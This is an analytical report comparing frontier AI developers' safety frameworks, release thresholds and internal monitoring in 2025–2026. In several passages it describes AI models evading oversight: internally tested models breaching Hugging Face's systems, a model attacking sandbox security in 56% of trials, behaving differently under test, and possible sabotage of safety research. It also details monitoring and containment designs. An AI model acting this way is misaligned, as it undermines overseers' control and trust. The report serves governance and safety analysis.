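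When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and what risk it poses, then draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but new ones are not automatically required. If Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too low, but it also allows Google to change a threshold after a model has reached it, so the reasons it gives for the change are important.

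For misuse, what Google requires next depends on the level:

- Below every level, the model can go out without further steps under the framework.
- At a Tracked Capability Level, Google must find that its safeguards have reduced the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level.
- At a CCL, it must make the same finding with the help of a safety case.

The framework sets no Tracked Capability Level for cyberattacks or manipulation, so it doesn't require a residual risk assessment for a model that comes close to the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for either. It might already require one for a model equally close to the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

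Requiring a safety case only for models that reach a critical capability level (CCL) reserves effort for the more dangerous models. A residual risk assessment can combine tests, threat models and judgement. A safety case has a stricter structure, so a reviewer can find a weak step more easily.

The residual risk assessment considers the record of similar misuse. A long record is informative about common crimes such as fraud or simple cyberattacks, but much less so about a biological attack with a chatbot's help. There may be no past cases of such an attack only because earlier models were not good enough to help.

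Google also writes that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation", so its standard takes benefits into account. As written, OpenAI's test is only whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Anthropic now commits to explaining why the benefits of its models justify their risks.

#### The exemption for trusted testers

Google can skip the capability assessment with trusted testers only if its governance body finds that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. The footnote that creates this exemption also mentions a safety case where the model has reached a CCL.

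This is sensible because twenty vetted researchers are much less likely to misuse a model than the public is, and their findings may improve the later assessment. But the argument depends on the testers being few and their access secure, and the footnote's only guide to size is "a small number". A company could gradually expand a trusted group until it resembled a general release. If Google did this, it would need a new reason for calling the deployment low-risk.

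### Anthropic's reports between releases

Before February 2026, Anthropic made each release depend on showing that the model's safeguards matched its capabilities. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and matched the levels to capability thresholds. Under the version of the policy adopted in May 2025, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standards and check that the model did not need stronger ones. If it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

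Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this system with a table. One column lists thresholds, a second gives Anthropic's own plans for each, and a third gives its recommendations for every developer. Anthropic no longer defines future safety levels as lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already has.

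#### The two chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. This is close to OpenAI's High threshold. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the developer's products or steal the model's weights. Anthropic expects to satisfy this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

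The higher threshold covers new weapons. Perhaps only hundreds of people in the world could design one, and Anthropic regards this scarcity as the main barrier. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of such a specialist, from designing the weapon to spreading it. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities. The May 2025 version described its highest weapons threshold as helping a state's weapons programme, so the new wording also covers smaller groups.

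Anthropic's plans and recommendations differ most at the higher threshold. It plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to such weapons early. It recommends that developers be able to withstand well-funded attackers, which would probably require about Security Level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog, explains that this level would protect against theft by state-level adversaries.

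#### Risk Reports and single-model analyses

In each Risk Report, Anthropic describes its threat models, its evidence about what its models can do, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It must also give an overall assessment, explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks, and review what it has done since the last report. The report is broader than a normal release check because the risks of several models can add up.

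The timing is looser, because reports can be six months apart and each describes Anthropic's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a modest upgrade the day after that date, almost seven months could pass before a Risk Report had to cover it. In the meantime, the public would still have information from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the abilities and safety tests of individual models.

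When a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of it that covers chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misalignment and automated research. Anthropic decides which models meet that description. The rule does not require Anthropic to publish the analysis before releasing the model, nor does it specify a finding that would prevent the release.

The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments, but the policy does not define what the officer must find. Anthropic's firmest promises to delay a model apply when the company has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that was dangerous only because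 of its knowledge of biology would not trigger either promise, although Anthropic has committed to keeping the ASL-3 protections for it.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy has changed less in practice than in wording. Before February 2026, Anthropic made ASL-3 safeguards a condition of release, and it still promises to maintain them. The rewrite matters more for dangers beyond the current level, where the older policy would have required stronger safeguards before release and the newer one mainly requires an explanation.

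### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not make generally available. In the model's 244-page system card, Anthropic said that a large increase in capabilities had led to this decision, and that it was using the model for defensive cybersecurity with a limited set of partners. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it did not release commercially.

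The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Version 3.4 has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None is about hacking. The policy's changelog records no removal of a cyber threshold between February and July 2026, so the version in force in April had none either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* also quoted the system card's statement that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements.

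In an earlier version of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed significant investigation and might need stronger safeguards. It set no threshold, but promised to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic had dropped this passage by the time it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, which was a measure of that type. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 contains no references to cyber operations and does not explain the omission. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

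The LessWrong commenter was replying to someone who took the system card's statement to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. The commenter preferred a more charitable reading, in which Anthropic limited the release in response to a specific threat but did not think the model posed the general dangers the policy covers. The two readings are compatible. A company may reasonably reserve one document for existential threats and handle hacking elsewhere. But as a result, one of Anthropic's most restrictive release decisions rested on its own discretion. Releasing the model to everyone would not have crossed any published cyber threshold, and the policy set no conditions for lifting the restriction later.

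Anthropic published a separate analysis of whether Mythos Preview was misaligned, which covered the possibility that a model with extensive access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The policy has a threshold for this kind of risk, but it did not cover the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

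In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. It made Claude Fable 5 available for general use, with extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Three months later OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for Astra, with a broad release and separate access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The arrangements were similar even though OpenAI had a published cyber threshold and Anthropic did not. Because of its threshold, OpenAI had to state publicly which level its model had reached, and the public could compare that statement with a definition from the year before.

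### When a rival's release counts

All three companies consider marginal risk, so another developer's behaviour can affect the checks each company runs. Their marginal-risk clauses differ in how much a company must prove and to whom.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival's model can affect | The level of safeguards that OpenAI requires in that area of capability | Whether Google accepts the residual risk, and how much security it applies to the weights | Whether Anthropic goes ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry |
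| Main conditions | Rigorous confirmation of the rival's release; no meaningful increase in overall risk; safeguards that remain more protective than the rival's | None in the clause itself | An analysis of competitors, of how the comparison affected the decision, of benefits, and of efforts to warn the public and promote regulation |
| Public disclosure | OpenAI must acknowledge the change and share information to support its claims | None in the clause itself | Part of the Risk Report, which Anthropic may redact |
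| Extra approval | None in the clause itself | None in the clause itself | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

Only OpenAI's clause explicitly limits how far standards can fall, by requiring its safeguards to remain better than the rival's. The critic of its framework doubted that OpenAI would keep this promise, but welcomed the section because it might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Under the same framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges a set of safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to acknowledge this step publicly, so a rival's release could influence a decision without anyone invoking the formal clause.

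Google's version is the easiest to use. Google considers the added risk of releasing its own model "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it normally recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

Arguments from marginal risk can be correct for each company and still understate the risk the companies create together. Suppose one poorly protected model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and a second would raise the chance to 1.1%. The second developer can truthfully say that its release adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Once both models are out, the first developer can say the same about its own model, because withdrawing it would only lower the risk to 1%. Each model appears to add little, although the risk would disappear if neither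 were available.

Anthropic comes closest to addressing this. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the total is limited. Under the same promise, both companies in the example would have to report the 1.1% as well as the 0.1%. That would stop either company from presenting the situation as safe, though it would not lower the risk. Anthropic promises only to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better and would cost no more to adopt. It does not have to keep its safeguards above those of the rival it is comparing itself with.

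### The argument over Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic defends its new policy by citing the collective action problem, and says that if it paused alone, it could no longer do safety research on advanced models. Google accepts part of this argument, writing that some safeguards have much less social value if only one company adopts them, and would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

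Williams and Freund report another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. If the consequences are less severe, the company has less reason to distort its own findings. This is a good argument for separating measurement from punishment, but a threshold that has no consequences also does little to restrain anyone.

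People disagree about how binding Anthropic's old commitment was. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and many readers took that to mean it would stop if necessary. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, which in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On this reading, the commitment was always conditional, and the rewrite made the conditions easier to see. They add that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding, and that some people have lost trust in the company because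 of this.

They worried most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, while keeping it credibly signals that the danger is serious, which might help solve the collective action problem. They doubted that a Risk Report would have the same effect, even if Anthropic found the risk unacceptably high and went ahead anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports or anything comparable.

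Even so, they ended up more favourable than they began. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate its contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. It also mattered to them that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and that its reports would cover internal models as well as public ones.

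This defence depends on the prediction that Anthropic would never have paused, in which case little was lost by withdrawing the promise. But if the promise had even a modest chance of stopping a dangerous release, the loss could be large, because a single such release might do enormous damage. Nobody outside the company can estimate that chance well, and the rewrite has made the prediction harder to test.

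The collective action argument also doesn't fully justify Anthropic's position. A long unilateral pause could help less careful rivals, but Williams and Freund suggest smaller promises that would hardly slow the company down, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

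Anthropic has since changed some details. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company may still pause in situations beyond those it lists. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 narrowed a promise to share the full text of each report with all staff who have regular security clearance. Anthropic now promises to share the full text with at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions with the rest.

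Outside scrutiny remains limited. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. In most other cases, as Williams and Freund point out, the company evaluates itself.

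## Checks during development and internal use

A check before release protects people only from harms that begin with the release. Some harms can begin earlier, as soon as a model exists on the company's computers or employees start using it. A model in development may also be less safe than the finished product because it may not have completed its safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Harms before release can reach people outside the company. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards compromised Hugging Face's systems.

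### Harms that need no release

Companies' security rules for model weights can apply during development, because a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights gets its abilities without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI requires stronger security during development for a model that reaches High in any category, though most other safeguards can wait until deployment. Google considers weight security when deciding whether a model is acceptable for further development. For its misuse thresholds, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends levels 3 and 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build far more powerful ones.

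Employees pose a different problem because they may legitimately use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Google thinks background checks and access limits are enough to prevent insiders from misusing models at its current misuse thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting access to models without safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

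The argument is stronger for lone attackers than for spies. Suppose one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon. A product with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing one such person. But a state that wants the model's weights can recruit an employee who has access to them.

Anthropic recommends much stricter controls for models that automate research. It thinks developers should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. It does plan to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour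 by people or models.

Automated research can also cause trouble without a release, because a company could keep a model to itself and use it to develop new models faster than anyone could check them. An unreleased model that is misaligned can do harm if it has access to something important. Anthropic expects the best opportunities for sabotage in the near term to be inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

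### OpenAI's Critical thresholds

OpenAI has the strictest written rule for models in development. It applies at the Critical threshold, which OpenAI defines for each Tracked Category:

- **Biological and chemical.** The model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the biological agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous. A model also qualifies if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention.
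- **Cybersecurity.** The model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention. Alternatively, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.
- **AI self-improvement.** The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or it has made AI progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

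For all three, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement was partly a placeholder that committed OpenAI to stop if it reached that level unprepared. Halting would be very expensive, so the company had a good reason to specify the safeguards early.

OpenAI does not say whether it must publish the safeguards it specifies, or whether it must halt when it only suspects that a model is Critical. Elsewhere, its framework says that a model "forecasted to reach" Critical needs additional safeguards during development, but a forecast alone may not require a halt.

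Below this level, a model at the High threshold for cybersecurity already needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI worries that such a model, if it could also act on its own for long periods, might get around the company's monitoring and make every other risk harder to track. To show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model can't do the necessary tasks alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that the system gives it no means of doing damage.

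### Automated AI research

All three companies have thresholds for automated research. Each describes both a model that can replace researchers and a period of unusually fast progress.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Faster progress | What the company must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards |
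| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost | Double the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Do ambitious security research, keep full logs, assess alignment, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |
| Google | A model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Secure the weights, and accept a safety case before external or high-risk internal deployment |

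Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one year, which is a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times rather than 18 times.

Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July 2026 it clarified that a steady pace does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. An example would be a chip shortage that would have halved the rate of progress if automated research had not kept it constant. That makes sense if the worry is that new dangers will appear faster than people can deal with them. But AI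 systems would be doing much of the research in this example, so they would have many opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic would have to catch that danger with its separate threshold for misaligned AI.

The tests based on pace may detect acceleration only after it has begun. OpenAI calls its measure a "lagging indicator", and Google's version requires that AI has already been used to speed up progress, though Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. A late warning is particularly bad here because the danger is that the company will run out of time to respond.

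A model's ability to automate AI research is in one respect easier to measure than its potential for misuse. Google doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than its own staff to automate AI research, so it can use its own progress as evidence. When it tests for misuse, it has to worry that an attacker will get more out of a model than its testers did.

### Misalignment and internal use

A threshold for biological risk can be based only on what the model is able to do, because the malicious intent comes from the user. For misalignment, the model's own tendencies also matter, since a highly capable model that never tries to deceive anyone may be safer than a weaker one that often does.

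Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings also depends on how people use the model. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and conceal its actions. Together, these must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Giving a model more access could therefore push it over the threshold without further training.

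Anthropic recommends that developers make a convincing argument that their models will not carry out such sabotage. At first, developers can argue that the models are not capable enough. As models improve, developers will need other evidence, such as code review, limits on each model's access, monitoring of internal use, and tests for a tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, partly because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. It commits only to Risk Reports that describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. The reports must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but employees can use the model before the public reads about it.

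Google begins with a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to find and use relevant facts about where it is running. A model reaches the level if it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk. It can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

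Google's rule for internal use depends on the type of risk:

| Threshold the model has reached | Must Google find the residual risk acceptable before high-risk internal deployment? | Before further development? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse (weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation) | No | No |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Yes | No |
| Automated or accelerated AI research | Yes, with a safety case | No |

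The last column shows the biggest difference from OpenAI. Google requires adequate security for the weights during further development, but it does not have to show that its other safeguards would contain the model. If one of its models reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for cyberattacks and no other threshold, Google could use it internally without a residual risk assessment. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Astra was dangerous mainly because of its hacking ability. Unless a model like it had also crossed one of Google's or Anthropic's thresholds for misalignment or research, only OpenAI would have had to check its behaviour formally during development.

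### How OpenAI handled Astra

After the July incident, and before saying anything publicly about Astra's level, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these workloads one by one and restarted them as it secured them. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

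On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

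By 18 August, some Astra training and tests met the new requirements, but many other workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. This was the longest of the pauses, but the run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause did not directly delay the model OpenAI was about to release.

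On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The results it published on recently disclosed flaws reflect the access it planned to give defenders through Daybreak Blue. They are therefore evidence of what Astra can do, but provide little evidence of how well the default product's safeguards work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

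#### The safeguards OpenAI specified

OpenAI wanted to guard against two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra itself, and said the second applied to internal development as well as public use. For development, it required stronger isolation for any code a model had written, and separated high-risk work from the internet so that a single failure should not give a model access. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing permissions in its research systems.

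In the new monitoring, automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

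Before this, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it had not monitored the model involved in the July breach because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a general problem when stronger precautions depend on the company's estimate of a model's ability. If the estimate is too low, the model may be mislabeled and go without the monitoring that could reveal the mistake.

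OpenAI also tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test covered only one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI had already seen.

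For the public version, OpenAI added a monitor similar to the one it used internally. This monitor automatically stops actions that seem unauthorised, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

#### The missing revision

OpenAI did not revise the framework first, although version 2 had led readers to expect it would. Its 1 September announcement about Astra linked to the April 2025 version, and at the end of that month OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It had described the safeguards it used for Astra but had not published a general standard for what a Critical model needs.

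### Did the Critical threshold work?

On a favourable reading, the threshold worked as intended, because OpenAI found a dangerous ability before release, told the public within a day, slowed its work and built new protections. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* considered it meaningful that OpenAI had used the framework to slow a model and not just to document its risk.

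On an unfavourable reading, OpenAI did not enforce the threshold the first time a model reached it. The written rule was to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Instead, OpenAI continued the work that met its new controls, wrote those controls while the work was going on, judged them sufficient and released the model within four weeks.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it had established only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had specified safeguards and could say that no halt was necessary. Stopping everything might also have delayed the safety research it needed to do on Astra.

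But if this defence is right, the rule is much weaker than it looks. A company controls when it formally declares a model Critical, so it could avoid ever having to halt by finishing its safeguards first. This wouldn't necessarily be dishonest, since confirming the rating took real testing. However, the rule would have no force during the weeks of uncertainty, when the company knows least about the model and a halt might be most useful.

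The threshold's effects are also hard to separate from those of the July incident. OpenAI linked the two-week training pause mainly to the incident, and would probably have strengthened its security even if Astra had been a weaker model. The clearest effects of the threshold are two smaller precautions that OpenAI explicitly tied to its decision that Astra might be Critical. It extended monitoring to all uses of the model with tools, and gave work on Astra its strictest level of security.

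The evidence suggests that the threshold made OpenAI more careful but did not work as a stopping rule. Its most serious failure was that OpenAI specified the safeguards only when it already had a finished model and strong commercial reasons to release it. If OpenAI had written the standard before the model existed, outsiders could have checked whether Astra met it.

The other companies also leave such decisions until late. Google writes that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, so that it can consider the threats at the time. Anthropic no longer lists controls for future models. This flexibility is useful because a list written in 2023 could easily have missed the attacks that matter in 2026. A company could still set part of the standard early, such as how often monitoring must catch a harmful action, without choosing the technology.

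### Safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

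卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, set out the guidelines in detail. The argument for a run should cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment.** Staff and automated tools look for flaws in the training data and tasks that could teach a model to cheat. They also track whether it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** Testers keep attacking the sandboxes and the systems around them to find weaknesses. The company keeps records of what its models do in a form that nobody can alter.
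- **Monitoring.** The system should catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case then writes a "dissent report" on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to several senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw later undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

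These rules improve on the Preparedness Framework in at least two ways. First, the guidelines would let the head of safety stop a run alone, whereas under the framework the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. Second, in August OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity they could not clear, but under the guidelines an unanswered alert stops the run automatically.

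People inside the company still hold the veto, and some of them are responsible for making its models more capable. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI tries to counter this by holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. The guidelines also call for tracing everything a misaligned model has contributed to, such as training data it generated or other models' answers it graded, because its influence could otherwise remain in the next model after the company retires it.

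凤凰网 also reported that OpenAI had just paused training of its latest model, after a growing number of accounts that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. The pause came less than a month after Astra's release, so the August safeguards had not settled how to train such models safely. In October OpenAI described new offline environments for training and testing. It had used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in these environments, found some, and resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

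In November OpenAI published further safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that training now takes place without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. The 35 seconds start when a person or system gives the instruction, whereas the hour that the August procedure could take included the time to raise an alert and decide whether it was real, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

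## How unlisted harms are handled before release

The three frameworks contain little about harms outside their lists, but OpenAI, at least, tests for some of these harms before release. It checks how a model responds to people who may be suicidal, to teenagers, and to users who may be growing dependent on it. It does not publish a score that a model must reach on these tests.

### What OpenAI tests

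OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes many of these tests. The broadest tests use sets of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use, and OpenAI measures how often the model's answers and actions stay within its safety policies. OpenAI builds the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations. It also switches off the filters and other protections around the model, which makes the test stricter because it counts bad answers that a filter would have blocked.

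Another test uses conversations involving self-harm and violence. Usually no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to notice a pattern across the whole conversation and try to calm the situation. OpenAI repeats the test with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra improved significantly on every version of the test.

For users under 18, OpenAI tests six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods or dangerous challenges. For example, the model should not take part in romantic roleplay with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas. OpenAI left its protections for teenagers on during these tests, so the scores measure the model and its safeguards together.

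OpenAI handles deception and other misaligned behaviour separately. Before most employees could use Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass what OpenAI calls "blocking" alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted use. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. These results are harder to interpret than those on self-harm, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and discusses each method's limits.

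Testing for bias is difficult for a different reason. OpenAI checks whether its models produce hateful material, which a grader can often recognise in a single answer. But a model could be polite to everyone and still give women more cautious career advice than men. Each answer might look fine alone, so the problem would appear only when someone compared many of them.

### Scores without a pass mark

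The scores for an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model in 2025, show how much these tests leave undecided. In an addendum to the model's system card, OpenAI compared the 15 August version with one it launched on 3 October. An AI grader judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policies. The table gives the share that did not, using the figures OpenAI published for some of the categories.

| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
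|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 95.9% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

Most of the scores improved, some of them greatly. OpenAI released the update with a score of 70.6% on threatening harassment, but a reader cannot tell from the published scores whether that counted as a pass or whether 60% would have prevented the release. The score for extremism fell slightly, which may have been chance, but the published scores come with no rule for how large a fall would have been too large.

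The problem is different for the last two rows, because OpenAI created the tests for emotional reliance and mental health with the October update. They did not exist when the August version was released, so a pass mark would not have helped. For about seven weeks, ChatGPT's default model was one that, when tested later, gave acceptable answers to only about a quarter of the hard mental health cases.

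There is a good reason not to publish a single fixed score. OpenAI keeps changing its tests and their difficult cases, so 90% on one set may be a worse result than 70% on a harder one. It warns readers not to compare scores directly across system cards. Scores can also be wrong. On 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health tests, because it had misconfigured the original run.

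A company could still publish a different type of rule, such as requiring a new model to do at least as well as the old one on the same test. OpenAI seems to do something similar. It reported that Astra did at least as well as Sol across its safety evaluations, though it presented this as a finding, not a condition of release.

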